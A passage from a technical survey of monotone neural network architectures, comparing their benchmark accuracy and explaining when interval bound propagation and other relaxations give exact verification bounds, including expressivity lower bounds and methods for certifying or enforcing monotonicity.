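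Deep lattice networks (You et al., 2017) avoid such tables by combining many small lattices. They also contain linear layers with non-negative weights on monotone inputs, and calibrators, which are piecewise linear functions of one variable. According to *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025), each layer's monotone outputs become monotone inputs to the next, so the whole network is monotone. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) reports that these networks outperformed earlier designs but still required a lot of computation in high dimensions.

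In the worked example with c = 1, the corner values are θ00 = 1, θ10 = 1, θ01 = 2 and θ11 = 3. They satisfy all four inequalities and give the lattice 1 + x2 + x1x2, which differs from f by at most 1/4. The lattice's exact range is [1, 3], but an interval analysis of the interpolation formula returns [0, 7] because it lets all four products range over [0, 1] independently. The verifier must therefore treat each lattice as a unit and evaluate it at its own two corners, which makes the bounds for the whole deep lattice network exact.

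### Integrals and bounded slopes

Two other designs allow weights of either sign. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, train an ordinary network g to represent the slope and integrate it:

F(x) = F(0) + ∫₀ˣ g(t) dt.

The last activation of g is ELU(v) + 1, which equals v + 1 for v ≥ 0 and e^v for v < 0. It is always positive, so F increases. g can also take other inputs, but F is then monotone only in x. Evaluating F requires numerical integration. To save memory during training, Wehenkel and Louppe integrate the gradient directly instead of storing every step of the integral.

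Only corner evaluation gives exact bounds here, because g is an unconstrained network and IBP bounds it loosely. Monotonicity is guaranteed only for the exact integral, which the program approximates. For example, if g(t) = e^(−10t), a rule that samples g once at the midpoint of [0, x] returns x·e^(−5x), which decreases once x passes 0.2. Sampling more points reduces these errors, but a proof about the running program still has to account for them.

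The other design takes up the added term from *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*:

f(x) = g(x) + λΣx_i, with every slope of g between −λ and λ.

The sum runs over the monotone inputs, and f has slopes between 0 and 2λ in each of them. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, developed this form further by normalising the weight matrices to keep the slopes of g within the limit. According to Igel, they also need the GroupSort activation, which sorts groups of neurons, because the limit would make the gradients too weak with ordinary activations. The slope limit also guarantees robustness to small input changes, but it prevents the network from representing monotone functions steeper than 2λ.

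IBP is loose for this design because it bounds g and the linear term separately. The worked example with c = 1 is a network of this kind, with g = 1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) and λ = 1. On the unit box, g ranges over [0, 1] and x1 + x2 over [0, 2], so IBP returns [0, 3], while the true range is [1, 3].

### Activations that bend both ways

Runje and Shankaranarayana return to non-negative weights and change the activations. They start from a convex activation ρ with ρ(0) = 0, such as ReLU, and construct two more:

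- a concave one, −ρ(−x), which for ReLU is min(0, x);
- a bounded one, which joins shifted pieces of the other two and for ReLU clips x to [−1, 1].

Each layer splits its neurons among three non-decreasing activation functions. With non-negative weights, the network is therefore monotone and interval bound propagation (IBP) is exact. In an illustration with x³ on [−1, 1], a non-negative ReLU network with 32 neurons fits barely better than one with 2, because such networks are convex and x³ is concave on [−1, 0]. A network that mixes the three activation functions fits both halves of the interval.

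The bounded activation can approximate a step function, so by the theorem of Daniels and Velikova, the design can approximate any continuous monotone function. The network constructed in the proof may need as many layers as there are inputs, but a few layers were enough in practice. Runje and Shankaranarayana also found that networks with mostly unbounded activations trained better, even though their proof relies on the bounded one.

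With ReLU-based activations, these networks are ReLU networks on which IBP is always exact. By the theorem of Baader and colleagues, they can therefore approximate max(x1, x2) arbitrarily closely but cannot compute it exactly.

### Four layers with alternating activations

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that the bounded activation is unnecessary and that the number of layers need not grow with the number of inputs. Their condition concerns saturation. An activation saturates on the left if it has a finite limit as its input goes to −∞, and on the right if it has one as its input goes to +∞. ReLU saturates on the left, and its point reflection, σ′(x) = −σ(−x) = min(0, x), saturates on the right.

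Their theorem concerns networks with non-negative weights, three hidden layers and an output layer. If the activations never decrease and alternate between saturating on the left and on the right, such networks can fit any monotone function at any finite set of points. Mikulincer and Reichman had proved a four-layer result for threshold neurons, which output only 0 or 1. Two layers of ReLU and its reflection can imitate one threshold layer, but this substitution leads to eight layers. Sartor and colleagues instead build the network directly. Number the points so that their target values never fall, and start with ReLU:

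1. Suppose point j has a higher target value than point i. Then j must exceed i in some coordinate, so a neuron with non-negative weights can be zero at i and positive at j.
2. Each neuron in the second layer, with activation min(0, x), combines these comparisons. The neuron for point i is negative at i and zero at every point with a higher number.
3. The third layer uses ReLU again. Its neuron for point i adds up the second-layer neurons for all lower-numbered points, and is positive exactly at point i and the points after it.
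4. The output layer adds these neurons with weights proportional to the increases in target value from one point to the next. At point i the increases add up to the right value.

A small case shows the mechanism. Suppose the output should be 0 at (2,0), 0 at (0,2) and 1 at (1,1), a set that Mikulincer and Reichman use to show the limits of two-layer threshold networks. The network

ReLU(1 + min(0, 2ReLU(x1 − 0.5) − 1) + min(0, 2ReLU(x2 − 0.5) − 1))

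fits all three. At (2,0) the term in x2 equals −1 and cancels the 1, at (0,2) the term in x1 does, and at (1,1) both terms are zero.

A monotone network that matches a continuous monotone function on a fine grid also approximates it at every other input, because the network's value there lies between its values at the grid points just below and above. For some functions, the required network size is exponential in the number of inputs.

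The same result explains a difference between non-negative and non-positive weights. Take two consecutive layers with non-positive weight matrices W1 and W2. Moving the minus signs through the activation gives

W2σ(W1x + b) = |W2|σ′(|W1|x − b).

Two non-positive layers therefore act like two non-negative layers with the reflected activation between them. A four-layer ReLU network with non-positive weights has two such pairs, so it is equivalent to a network with non-negative weights and the activations min(0, x), ReLU and min(0, x). Because the activations alternate, such networks can approximate every continuous monotone function, while non-negative ReLU networks of any depth produce only convex functions. The ramp of Baader and colleagues relies on the same effect. IBP is exact whether the weights are all non-negative or all non-positive.

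Being able to represent a function does not make a network easy to train. In a non-positive ReLU network with zero biases, a positive input makes every neuron in the first layer inactive, while a negative input can shut off the second. Sartor and colleagues also measured average gradients at the start of training in networks 128 neurons wide, which had to learn cos(x) + x:

| Network | 4 layers | 10 layers |
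|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 0.0019 | 0.00099 |
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | 3.54 | 3,311 |
| Activation switch | 0.010 | 1.259 |

With non-negative weights, a layer adds up many positive numbers, which pushes sigmoids into their flat region and makes ReLU outputs grow from layer to layer.

The activation switch is their remedy. Let W⁺ contain the positive entries of an unconstrained matrix W, and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A layer then computes

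W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

The function σ(−x) falls as x rises, so multiplying it by a negative weight gives a term that rises with x, and the layer is monotone for every W. This second term equals |W⁻|σ′(x), where σ′(x) = −σ(−x) is the reflection of σ. The sign of a weight therefore selects the activation or its reflection, and training can change that choice. All paths are positive, so IBP is exact. The networks could be trained with PyTorch's default initialisation. It remains open whether activations that saturate on neither side, such as leaky ReLU, can give the same approximation result.

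### Learned curves on every connection

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, replaces the single weight on each connection with a learned function of one variable, which users can plot and inspect. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, introduced a monotone version, MKAN, in which output j of a layer is

Σ_i [e^(p_ij) φ_ij(x_i) + e^(q_ij) ReLU(x_i)] + b_j.

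Each φ_ij is a cubic B-spline, a smooth curve built as a weighted sum of fixed bumps. The curve increases if the weights on successive bumps increase, so MKAN learns the first weight freely and adds a positive amount e^ω to get each later one. An earlier design, MonoKAN, enforced monotonicity by correcting the parameters during training, whereas MKAN needs only ordinary gradient descent. IBP is exact if the verifier evaluates each curve at the ends of its interval, but bounding the bumps separately gives loose results because each bump rises and then falls. Increasing weights guarantee an increasing curve only on the interval that the spline's grid covers. MKAN's grid does not adapt, which Krasnov and colleagues list as a limitation, so a verifier should check that values from earlier layers stay inside that interval.

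Krasnov and colleagues also prove that a monotone network with twice as many output features as an unconstrained one can group data in the same way, if each group fits inside a ball. The proof splits every non-monotone feature into an increasing and a decreasing part. It shows that a suitable monotone network exists, but training may not find it. In their tests on handwritten digits and on measurements of dry beans, a KAN's accuracy fell between that of an MKAN with the same number of features and one with twice as many.

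### Accuracy on the shared benchmarks

Papers on monotone networks mostly use the same five tabular datasets. Three are classification tasks that predict reoffending (COMPAS), loan default and heart disease. The other two are regression tasks that predict the number of comments on a blog post and the fuel economy of a car. Krasnov and colleagues published the newest comparison in June 2026 but left out the results of Sartor and colleagues. The table combines the two papers. Figures for the sigmoid, original min-max, lattice and activation-switch networks come from Sartor and colleagues, and the rest from Krasnov and colleagues, with the best variant of each design. "IBP exact" assumes that the verifier treats maxima, lattices and splines as units and that only monotone inputs vary.

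| Design | IBP exact | COMPAS, % correct | Loans, % correct | Heart, % correct | Blog, root mean squared error | Cars, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, sigmoid | yes | 69.3 | 65.2 | 89 | 0.154 | 10.31 |
| Min-max | yes | 67.8 | 64.9 | 75 | 0.163 | 10.14 |
| Deep lattice | yes | 67.9 | 65.1 | 86 | 0.161 | 13.34 |
| Bounded slopes plus λΣx_i | no | 69.3 | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.155 | 7.58 |
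| Mixed activations | yes | 69.2 | 65.3 | 89 | 0.156 | 8.37 |
| Smooth min-max | yes | 69.5 | 65.5 | 91.3 | 0.154 | 7.51 |
| Activation switch | yes | 69.5 | 65.4 | 94 | 0.149 | 7.34 |
| MKAN | yes | 69.6 | 65.5 | 89.6 | 0.154 | 6.7 |

Designs with exact IBP bounds do as well as the one without, so exactness does not appear to reduce accuracy on these tasks. The table is weaker evidence about which design is best, because the newer designs differ by at most 0.4 percentage points on COMPAS. For plain non-negative networks on the same dataset, Runje and Shankaranarayana list 67.3% and Sartor and colleagues 69.3%, so training details can matter more than architecture. On the car data, the reported spread of MKAN's error is ±4.2, which covers most of the other results.

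The tasks are also small. The car data have 7 input features, the COMPAS and heart data have 13 each, and the loan data have 28. The blog data have about 280, but many are usually zero. Runje and Shankaranarayana needed only 2,317 parameters for COMPAS and 177 for the loan data, even though the loan data have half a million examples.

Few of the features are monotone: 4 of 13 for COMPAS, 2 of 13 for heart disease, 5 of 28 for loans, 3 of 7 for cars and 8 for the blog data. Igel warns that the results may therefore reflect how a network handles its unconstrained inputs more than how it handles the monotone ones. The imbalance also limits how much monotonicity helps verification. If a query lets all 13 heart-disease features vary, the verifier still has to search over the 11 unconstrained ones.

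## What monotone networks cannot express, or express only at great size

Requiring a network to be monotone limits it in three ways:

- It cannot match a function that is not monotone.
- Its architecture may exclude some monotone functions too.
- Some monotone functions need far more neurons when every neuron has to be monotone.

Every monotone network has the limit on non-monotone functions. The other two depend on the architecture.

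### Functions that are not monotone

Suppose x ≤ y but the target function f drops by D from x to y. A monotone network N has N(x) ≤ N(y), so its errors at the two points add up to at least D, and one of them is at least D/2. Now let D be the largest such drop on the box, and let U(x) be the highest value that f takes at any point of the box at or below x. Then U is monotone and exceeds f by between 0 and D, so U − D/2 is a monotone function that is never off by more than D/2.

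In the worked example with c = 1.5, the largest drop is 0.5, from (0,0) to (1,0), so no monotone function gets closer than 0.25. Here U is the worked example with c = 1, and U − 0.25 is a best monotone approximation.

### The maximum of two numbers

ReLU networks with non-negative weights compute only convex functions, so they cannot express monotone functions such as √x. They also cannot express some functions that are both monotone and convex, such as the maximum of n numbers. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck et al., 2025) proves that no such network, of any size or depth, can approximate this maximum arbitrarily well.

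For two inputs, a short argument uses only the corners of the unit square. Every non-negative ReLU network N satisfies

N(1,1) + N(0,0) ≥ N(1,0) + N(0,1).

In other words, raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds at least as much when x2 is 1 as when x2 is 0. The inputs themselves satisfy this with equality, as do constants, and adding functions with non-negative weights preserves it. It remains to check that applying ReLU to a neuron's input v preserves it too:

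- If v(0,0) ≥ 0, all four values are non-negative, because v is monotone, and ReLU leaves them unchanged.
- If v(0,0) < 0 and both v(1,0) and v(0,1) are positive, then v(1,1) ≥ v(1,0) + v(0,1) − v(0,0), which is more than v(1,0) + v(0,1).
- If v(0,0) < 0 and only one of v(1,0) and v(0,1) is positive, v(1,1) is at least as large as that one. If neither is positive, the right-hand side is zero after the ReLU.

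For the maximum, the left side is 1 + 0 = 1 and the right side is 1 + 1 = 2. If N is within e of the maximum at every corner, then 1 + 2e ≥ 2 − 2e, so e is at least 1/4. The function (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/4 has error exactly 1/4, so extra neurons and layers do not help. With more than two inputs, fixing all but two at zero gives the same bound.

The argument also rules out a network that is wrong at a corner but accurate almost everywhere else. N satisfies the inequality on every square inside the unit square, since shifting and scaling the inputs keeps the weights non-negative. On a square of side 1/2 with lower corner (a, b), the maximum violates the inequality by 1/2 − |a − b|, so N's errors at the four corners must add up to at least that much. The average violation over all such squares is 1/3. As the square moves, its four corners cover the unit square evenly, so the average error of N is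 at least a quarter of 1/3, or 1/12.

Bakaev and colleagues instead use slopes, showing that in a non-negative ReLU network no slope falls when the inputs rise. The maximum has slope 1 in x1 where x1 > x2, and slope 0 where x1 < x2. A convex function that approximates it with a very small average error would need a slope in x1 near 1 somewhere in the region where x1 is in [1/4, 1/2] and x2 in [0, 1/4], and near 0 somewhere in the region where x1 is in [1/2, 3/4] and x2 in [3/4, 1]. Both inputs are at least as large in the second region as in the first, so the slope would fall as the inputs rise, which is impossible in such a network. Their proof gives a smaller bound on the average error, 1/2048.

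The worked example with c = 1 satisfies the corner inequality, since 3 + 1 ≥ 1 + 2, but fails to be convex. The maximum is convex but fails the inequality. Even functions that pass both tests may be out of reach. Bakaev and colleagues give an example with three inputs, which can be written as

max(ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), x1 + x2 + x3).

At least one function is monotone and convex, with slopes that never fall, yet no non-negative ReLU network computes it. Nobody has yet characterised the functions that these networks compute exactly.

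The obstacle is specific to this architecture. Min-max networks compute the maximum exactly, and networks that alternate ReLU with its reflection approximate it as closely as desired.

### Negative weights on the inputs only

An input-convex neural network, or ICNN, is a ReLU network in which only the weights on the original inputs may be negative. It is convex but need not be monotone. ICNNs can compute every convex piecewise linear function, including the maximum:

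max(x1, …, xn) = xn + ReLU(max(x1, …, x(n−1)) − xn).

Applying this formula repeatedly takes n − 1 hidden layers, and Bakaev and colleagues prove that no ICNN can do it with fewer.

The proof represents a maximum of linear functions as a shape, the smallest convex set that contains their slope vectors. Adding two functions adds each point of one shape to each point of the other, and a ReLU extends a shape to include one more point. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex with n corners, such as a triangle for n = 3. A simplex is a sum of other shapes only if they are all scaled and shifted copies of it, so addition cannot build a simplex from simpler shapes. Each layer of ReLUs can therefore add only one corner, and going from a single point to n corners takes n − 1 layers.

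Unrestricted networks need far less depth. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that two hidden layers suffice for every continuous piecewise linear function. That includes the maximum of ten numbers, for which the restricted networks need nine. But a shallow network may be very wide. One of the paper's two constructions sums n!·2^(n−2) pieces for n inputs, nearly a billion for ten, before some further corrections.

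Some functions that non-negative ReLU networks can compute still require many layers. One example is the largest sum of consecutive inputs ending at xₙ, or zero if all those sums are negative. A non-negative network can compute this with n hidden layers, each of which adds the next input to the running result and applies a ReLU. Bakaev and colleagues prove that no non-negative network can do it with fewer.

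### How many layers threshold neurons need

A threshold neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. If its weights are non-negative, its output never decreases as an input increases. Because this output is not convex, networks of threshold neurons are not restricted to convex functions, as ReLU networks with non-negative weights are. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that three hidden layers of such threshold neurons and an output layer can approximate every continuous monotone function.

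Their network fits a grid of n points in d dimensions with (d + 2)n neurons. Its layers follow much the same steps as Sartor and colleagues' construction, but use threshold neurons instead of ReLU and its reflection. Approximating a function whose slope is at most L to within ε takes (d + 2)(L√d/ε)^d neurons. With ten inputs, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^16 neurons, so the network that the theorem guarantees may be too large to be practical.

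A monotone threshold network with one hidden layer cannot fit every monotone data set. Mikulincer and Reichman prove this with the three-point set from the previous section, which has targets 0 at (2,0), 0 at (0,2) and 1 at (1,1). These targets are consistent with monotonicity because no two of the points are comparable. Take a hidden neuron with non-negative weights w1 and w2 that outputs 1 when w1x1 + w2x2 ≥ b. If it is on at (1,1), then w1 + w2 ≥ b. Twice the larger weight is at least w1 + w2, so the neuron is also on at (2,0) or (0,2). Every neuron that contributes to the network's output N(1,1) therefore also contributes to N(2,0) or N(0,2), so N(2,0) + N(0,2) ≥ N(1,1), which contradicts the targets because they would make the left side 0 and the right side 1.

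This argument assumes that the output layer has no bias. Mikulincer and Reichman describe a bias as straightforward to include, but it breaks the example. Two neurons that turn on at x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ 1, with an output bias of −1, fit all three points. Adding a fourth target, 0 at (0,0), repairs it. The inequality becomes

N(2,0) + N(0,2) ≥ N(1,1) + N(0,0),

and a bias adds the same amount to both sides. This version holds for one hidden layer with any activation that never decreases, because the larger of 2w1 and 2w2 is at least w1 + w2 and the smaller is at least 0.

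Scaled to the unit square, the inequality shows that no such network approximates min(x1, x2) with an error below 1/8. Daniels and Velikova had found a function with the same error bound for sigmoid networks. Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether two hidden layers of threshold neurons are enough.

Forbidding negative weights also increases the number of neurons needed to fit data. Along a rising sequence of n points, a monotone threshold neuron can switch on once and never switches off. Giving each point a different output therefore takes at least n − 1 neurons in the first layer. Unrestricted threshold networks can fit n well-separated points using a number of neurons that grows only like √n.

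### Monotone functions that need exponentially many neurons

Mikulincer and Reichman use results about logic circuits to prove that, for some monotone functions, a monotone network must be exponentially larger than an unrestricted one. On inputs of 0 and 1, a threshold neuron can act as an AND gate (x1 + x2 ≥ 2) or an OR gate (x1 + x2 ≥ 1), but a NOT gate needs a negative weight. Circuits of AND and OR gates alone compute only monotone functions. The corresponding question for circuits is whether adding NOT gates can make a circuit for a monotone function much smaller.

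Razborov showed in 1985 that NOT gates can make a circuit for a monotone function much smaller. His example was deciding whether a graph has a perfect matching, which is a set of edges that pairs up all the vertices. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide this, so there is a polynomial-size circuit with NOT gates, but Razborov proved that circuits without them need more than polynomially many gates. Tardos proved an exponential gap for another function in 1988, building on work by Razborov and by Alon and Boppana. That function assigns each graph a number between the size of its largest clique and the number of colours needed to give adjacent vertices different colours. It can be computed in polynomial time, and adding edges never lowers it.

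Mikulincer and Reichman extend Tardos's function from 0–1 inputs to the whole unit box, using the interpolation formula of a lattice. If each input is the probability that an edge is present, the extended function is the expected value of Tardos's function on the resulting random graph. The extended function is monotone because Tardos's function is.

Suppose a small monotone threshold network approximates the extended function with an error below 1/2. Rounding its output at 0–1 inputs then gives the exact integer value. A circuit of polynomially many AND and OR gates can replace each threshold neuron with non-negative weights, which would produce a small circuit without NOT gates for Tardos's function. No such circuit exists, so the network needs at least e^(d^α) neurons for d inputs and some constant α > 0.

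An unrestricted network can imitate a procedure that randomly draws many 0–1 inputs with the given probabilities, runs a small circuit on each and averages the results. Mikulincer and Reichman show that one fixed choice of random bits works for all inputs, so the network needs no randomness. For any fixed error, its size is polynomial in d.

The theorem concerns threshold neurons and the largest error over the box. Mikulincer and Reichman do not extend it to sigmoids or to average squared error. It requires every neuron to be monotone, so it does not cover designs that contain an unrestricted network, such as those that integrate a positive slope or add λΣx_i. It does cover threshold networks with sign agreement, because reversing the neurons whose paths to the output are negative makes every neuron monotone without changing the network's size. Constraining the signs of the weights to make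 IBP exact can therefore require an exponentially larger network. Corner evaluation avoids this increase because it only requires the function as a whole to be monotone.

### Bounds from linear programming

In *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, Hertrich and Loho (2024) obtain exponential lower bounds by a different method. They study networks of maxout neurons, each of which outputs the larger of two weighted sums. A ReLU is a maxout neuron with one sum fixed at zero, so the bounds also apply to ReLU networks with the same weight restrictions.

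Their method turns a network into a linear program. Each neuron y = max(a, b) becomes two inequalities, y ≥ a and y ≥ b. If only the weights on the original inputs may be negative, raising one y never loosens the constraint on another, so any y that satisfies the inequalities is at least the neuron's true value. The smallest output the program allows is therefore the network's true output. A network of s neurons becomes a program with 2s inequalities.

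This also helps verification, because adding the limits of a box to the program and minimising the output gives the exact minimum of an ICNN over the box in polynomial time, even when the ICNN is not monotone. The maximum is harder to find. A convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, but without monotonicity that could be any of the 2^n corners.

Hertrich and Loho use the same conversion to prove that some functions need large networks. In the maximum-weight matching problem, every pair of n points has a weight, and the goal is to find the greatest total weight of a set of pairs that share no point. This maximum is a monotone, convex and piecewise linear function of the weights. Edmonds's algorithm computes it in polynomial time, but Rothvoß proved that every linear program describing the set of matchings needs exponentially many inequalities, 2^Ω(n), even with extra variables.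 A small monotone network or ICNN for the matching function could be converted into a small linear program, so no such network exists. The same bound holds for the travelling salesperson problem.

Even if a network only has to approximate the answer, so that for non-negative weights its output lies between the true value and 1 + ε times that value, it still needs 2^Ω(min(n, 1/ε)) neurons.

These results are weaker than Mikulincer and Reichman's in that they do not include a small unrestricted network for comparison. Hertrich and Loho know of no piecewise linear function that is computable in polynomial time but provably needs large unrestricted networks. They show that every maxout network is the difference of two monotone maxout networks of the same size, so any advantage of unrestricted networks beyond a factor of two in size comes from a single subtraction.

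### Exact range, inexact relaxation

Verifiers also have trouble with the maximum, although two evaluations give its exact range on any box. Baader and colleagues extend their result on IBP to every relaxation that treats neurons one at a time, showing that none is exact on every box for any ReLU network that computes the maximum. The tightest such relaxation is the triangle relaxation, which bounds each neuron from below by the lines 0 and v and from above by the upper line of the linear relaxation.

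The usual network for the maximum of x1 and x2 is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). On the unit square, the ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1], so the ReLU's linear upper bound is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Adding x2 gives an upper bound of (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 for the network, which reaches 3/2 at (1,1), while the true maximum is 1.

Every other network for the same function also has a loose upper bound on some small square. A finite network has finitely many creases, so some point on the diagonal x1 = x2 has a small square around it where every neuron either stays in one state or switches exactly on the diagonal. Baader and colleagues show that a network with a single ReLU can replace the original on this square without loosening the relaxation. This simplified network must again be x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), so if the square has side h, the original network's upper bound is too high by at least h/2.

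For every convex piecewise linear function of one variable, linear relaxations give exact bounds for some ReLU network that computes it, though IBP cannot always achieve this. Relaxations that treat several neurons together can do this for every piecewise linear function of one variable, convex or not. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that these relaxations are also inexact in general, but that they become exact if polynomially many suitable neurons are added to the network, or if the verifier splits the input set into convex pieces.

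These impossibility results apply to networks that compute a function exactly, and they no longer hold if a small error is acceptable. The networks with alternating activations can come within any ε > 0 of the maximum, so their exact IBP bounds are within ε of its true range on every box. An engineer who deploys such a monotone network keeps exact bounds and loses at most ε in accuracy. An earlier theorem that Baader and colleagues cite shows that for every continuous function on a bounded closed set, monotone or not, and any ε > 0, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within ε of the function's true range on every box.

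### Where interval arithmetic fails

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, trace the inexactness of IBP to functions that take the same value at different points. They prove that if a ReLU network outputs v at two points, then some box strictly inside the smallest box containing both points has IBP bounds that include v, even if the network never outputs v in that inner box.

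The maximum is again an example. It equals 1 at (1,0) and (0,1), and the smallest box containing these points is the unit square. On any closed box strictly inside the square, the maximum stays below 1. But for every ReLU network that computes it, IBP gives an upper bound of at least 1 on some such box.

In one dimension, a monotone function that takes the same value at two points is constant between them, so the theorem causes no difficulty. The theorem matters when the function rises and then falls. Mirman and colleagues consider a classifier that must give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0. Adjacent points are 2 apart, so the largest possible radius of robustness is 1. A network that is robust at every radius below 1 must output 0 at −1 and at 1, where the sign changes. By the theorem, IBP bounds on some interval strictly between −1 and 1 include 0, so IBP cannot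 prove that the output is positive there. IBP therefore cannot prove any ReLU network robust at all radii below 1.

The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues place points 2 apart on a line with alternating labels and require the network to output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot prove any such network robust once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, or nine points when α = 0.5. A network with one hidden layer can still classify any finite set of points on a line robustly up to the largest possible radius, even when IBP cannot prove it.

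IBP can prove deeper networks robust at radii arbitrarily close to the largest. For the three points, the function 1 − |x| has the right signs, and within 0.9 of each point its output is at least 0.1 from zero. IBP can therefore prove a network robust at radius 0.9 if the network's IBP bounds are within 0.05 of this function's true range. As the radius approaches 1, the permitted error shrinks to zero, so each larger radius may require a different network.

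## Training and checking ordinary networks for monotone structure

Ordinary ReLU networks can have weights of either sign, so they avoid the limits of making every neuron monotone, but their design does not guarantee that the whole function is monotone. Training can still make them easier to bound. One way is to penalise the network where its output falls as an input rises, and then prove that the trained network is monotone, so that evaluating it at two corners of an input box gives exact bounds. Another is to train on the network's IBP bounds, which tightens those bounds but does not make the function monotone.

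### Why a penalty is not a proof

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, add the following term to the training loss:

λ · (average over x of Σ_i max(0, −∂f/∂x_i)²).

The sum runs over the inputs in which the network should be monotone, and only negative derivatives contribute. Liu and colleagues estimate the average from 1,024 new random points in the input box at each training step.

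If the exact average were zero, the network would be monotone, but a sample can miss the places where the derivative is negative. Suppose a network with 13 inputs decreases only in a cube of side 0.1, and so volume 10^−13, at one corner of the unit box. If training draws about ten million points over ten thousand steps, the chance that any of them lands in the cube is about one in a million. If none does, the penalty is zero throughout training, yet corner evaluation could give false bounds on a box that overlaps the cube.

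Plotting the output against one feature at a time can also mislead. Liu and colleagues trained a network with this kind of penalty on COMPAS, where the predicted risk of reoffending should rise with four counts of past convictions. For one person in the data, the risk rose with each of the four counts separately. But the network gave a higher risk to a hypothetical person with lower counts and otherwise identical features. The plots missed this violation because each varied only one count.

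### Checking the sign of the derivative

Liu and colleagues prove monotonicity by finding the smallest derivative anywhere in the box. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ_i a_i ReLU(w_i·x + b_i), the derivative with respect to input j is

Σ_i a_i w_ij z_i,

where z_i is 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is not. Let l_i and u_i be the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input over the box. Two linear constraints tie z_i to x:

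- w_i·x + b_i ≤ u_i z_i, which forces z_i = 1 when the neuron's input is positive;
- w_i·x + b_i ≥ l_i(1 − z_i), which forces z_i = 0 when it is negative.

Minimising the derivative under these constraints is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the minimum derivative is at least zero for every input in which the network should be monotone, the network is monotone in those inputs on the whole box.

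In the worked example, the first neuron is always active, so z1 = 1. The derivatives are 1 − c·z2 with respect to x1 and 1 + c·z2 with respect to x2. The second neuron is active in only part of the box, so the minima of these derivatives are 1 − c and 1. The check accepts c = 1 and rejects c = 1.5, while the sign-agreement test rejects both.

When an input lies exactly on a crease, the constraints allow either value of z_i. If two neurons share a crease, the program may combine values that never occur together off the crease and return a minimum that is too low. This error can cause the check to reject a monotone network, but not to accept one that isn't monotone.

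The solver doesn't need to find the exact minimum, because branch and bound produces lower bounds as it runs, and any lower bound of at least zero proves monotonicity. If the check fails, Liu and colleagues multiply λ by 10 and retrain. With the plain penalty, the smallest derivative always ended up slightly below zero, so they modified the penalty with a small constant. The loop is not guaranteed to end, and large values of λ sometimes made training fail until they lowered the learning rate.

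They considered exact solutions impractical for around 1,000 integer variables, so they check deep networks in blocks of two layers. If every block is monotone, so is the network, and they apply the penalty to each block to make this likely. The condition is not necessary, since a monotone network may contain blocks that are not monotone. With single-layer blocks, the check would reduce to reading the signs of the weights. A two-layer block can be monotone even if it contains negative paths, as long as other paths outweigh them. In four examples of trained networks, between 28% and 43% of the paths were negative. IBP is therefore not guaranteed to be exact on these networks, but corner evaluation is.

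Checking a two-layer network with 100 neurons in the first layer took under 4 seconds on a 48-core computer. Test accuracy was 68.8% on COMPAS, about one percentage point above a deep lattice network, and 65.2% on the loan data, almost the same as the lattice network. These were the best results at the time, but the activation-switch networks of Sartor and colleagues have since been slightly more accurate on both datasets and need no check.

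Liu and colleagues also combined chest X-rays with two monotone features, age and number of follow-up examinations. Their network reached 66.3% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for a deep lattice network. But they trained the image-processing layers along with the rest of their network, while the lattice network used fixed image features. With fixed features, their own method reached only 62.3%, so the gain came from training the image layers.

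### Making predictions monotone with an envelope

Retraining is unnecessary if the deployed system corrects the network's predictions. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the network's output f(x) with the highest value f takes at any point whose monotone features are at or below those of x and whose other features are the same. This upper envelope is monotone for any f, because raising a monotone feature of x only adds points to the set over which the maximum is taken. The lower envelope instead uses the lowest value f takes at any point whose monotone features are at or above those of x, again with the other features the same.

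The upper envelope is the function U from the previous section. In the worked example with c = 1.5, it raises the output at (1,0) from 0.5 to 1, because f(0,0) = 1.

A search over several monotone features must cover them jointly. Sivaraman and colleagues show that searching along each feature separately and taking the largest result may not give a monotone function.

The method computes the envelope only at the input for each prediction, using a solver for logical formulas with linear arithmetic to find the point with the highest value. This is much easier than searching for the worst violation between any two points, because one of the points is already fixed. On a dataset of car fuel economy, computing the envelope added a few seconds per prediction, while finding the worst pair for a single feature took 48 minutes. Prediction time grew with the size of the network.

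If monotonicity is required in every input, the upper envelope at x is the maximum of f over the box from the lowest allowed input up to x. The system must therefore solve an exact verification problem for every prediction. Evaluating the envelope at the lowest and highest corners of an input box gives its exact bounds over that box, but the original network may produce values outside them.

The ordinary networks in these experiments were far from monotone. Up to half of the examples in the car data had a counterexample, and on one dataset the share reached 98%. Correcting the predictions still changed accuracy very little. Sivaraman and colleagues also trained the networks on counterexamples. In regression, they labelled each training point and its counterexamples with the average of the network's predictions for them. In classification, they gave the counterexamples the training point's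 label. This removed an average of 62% of the counterexamples on test data, so a guarantee still required the envelope. The table gives mean squared errors with one monotone feature, either the car's weight or the local crime rate.

| Method | Fuel economy | Boston house prices |
|---|---|---|
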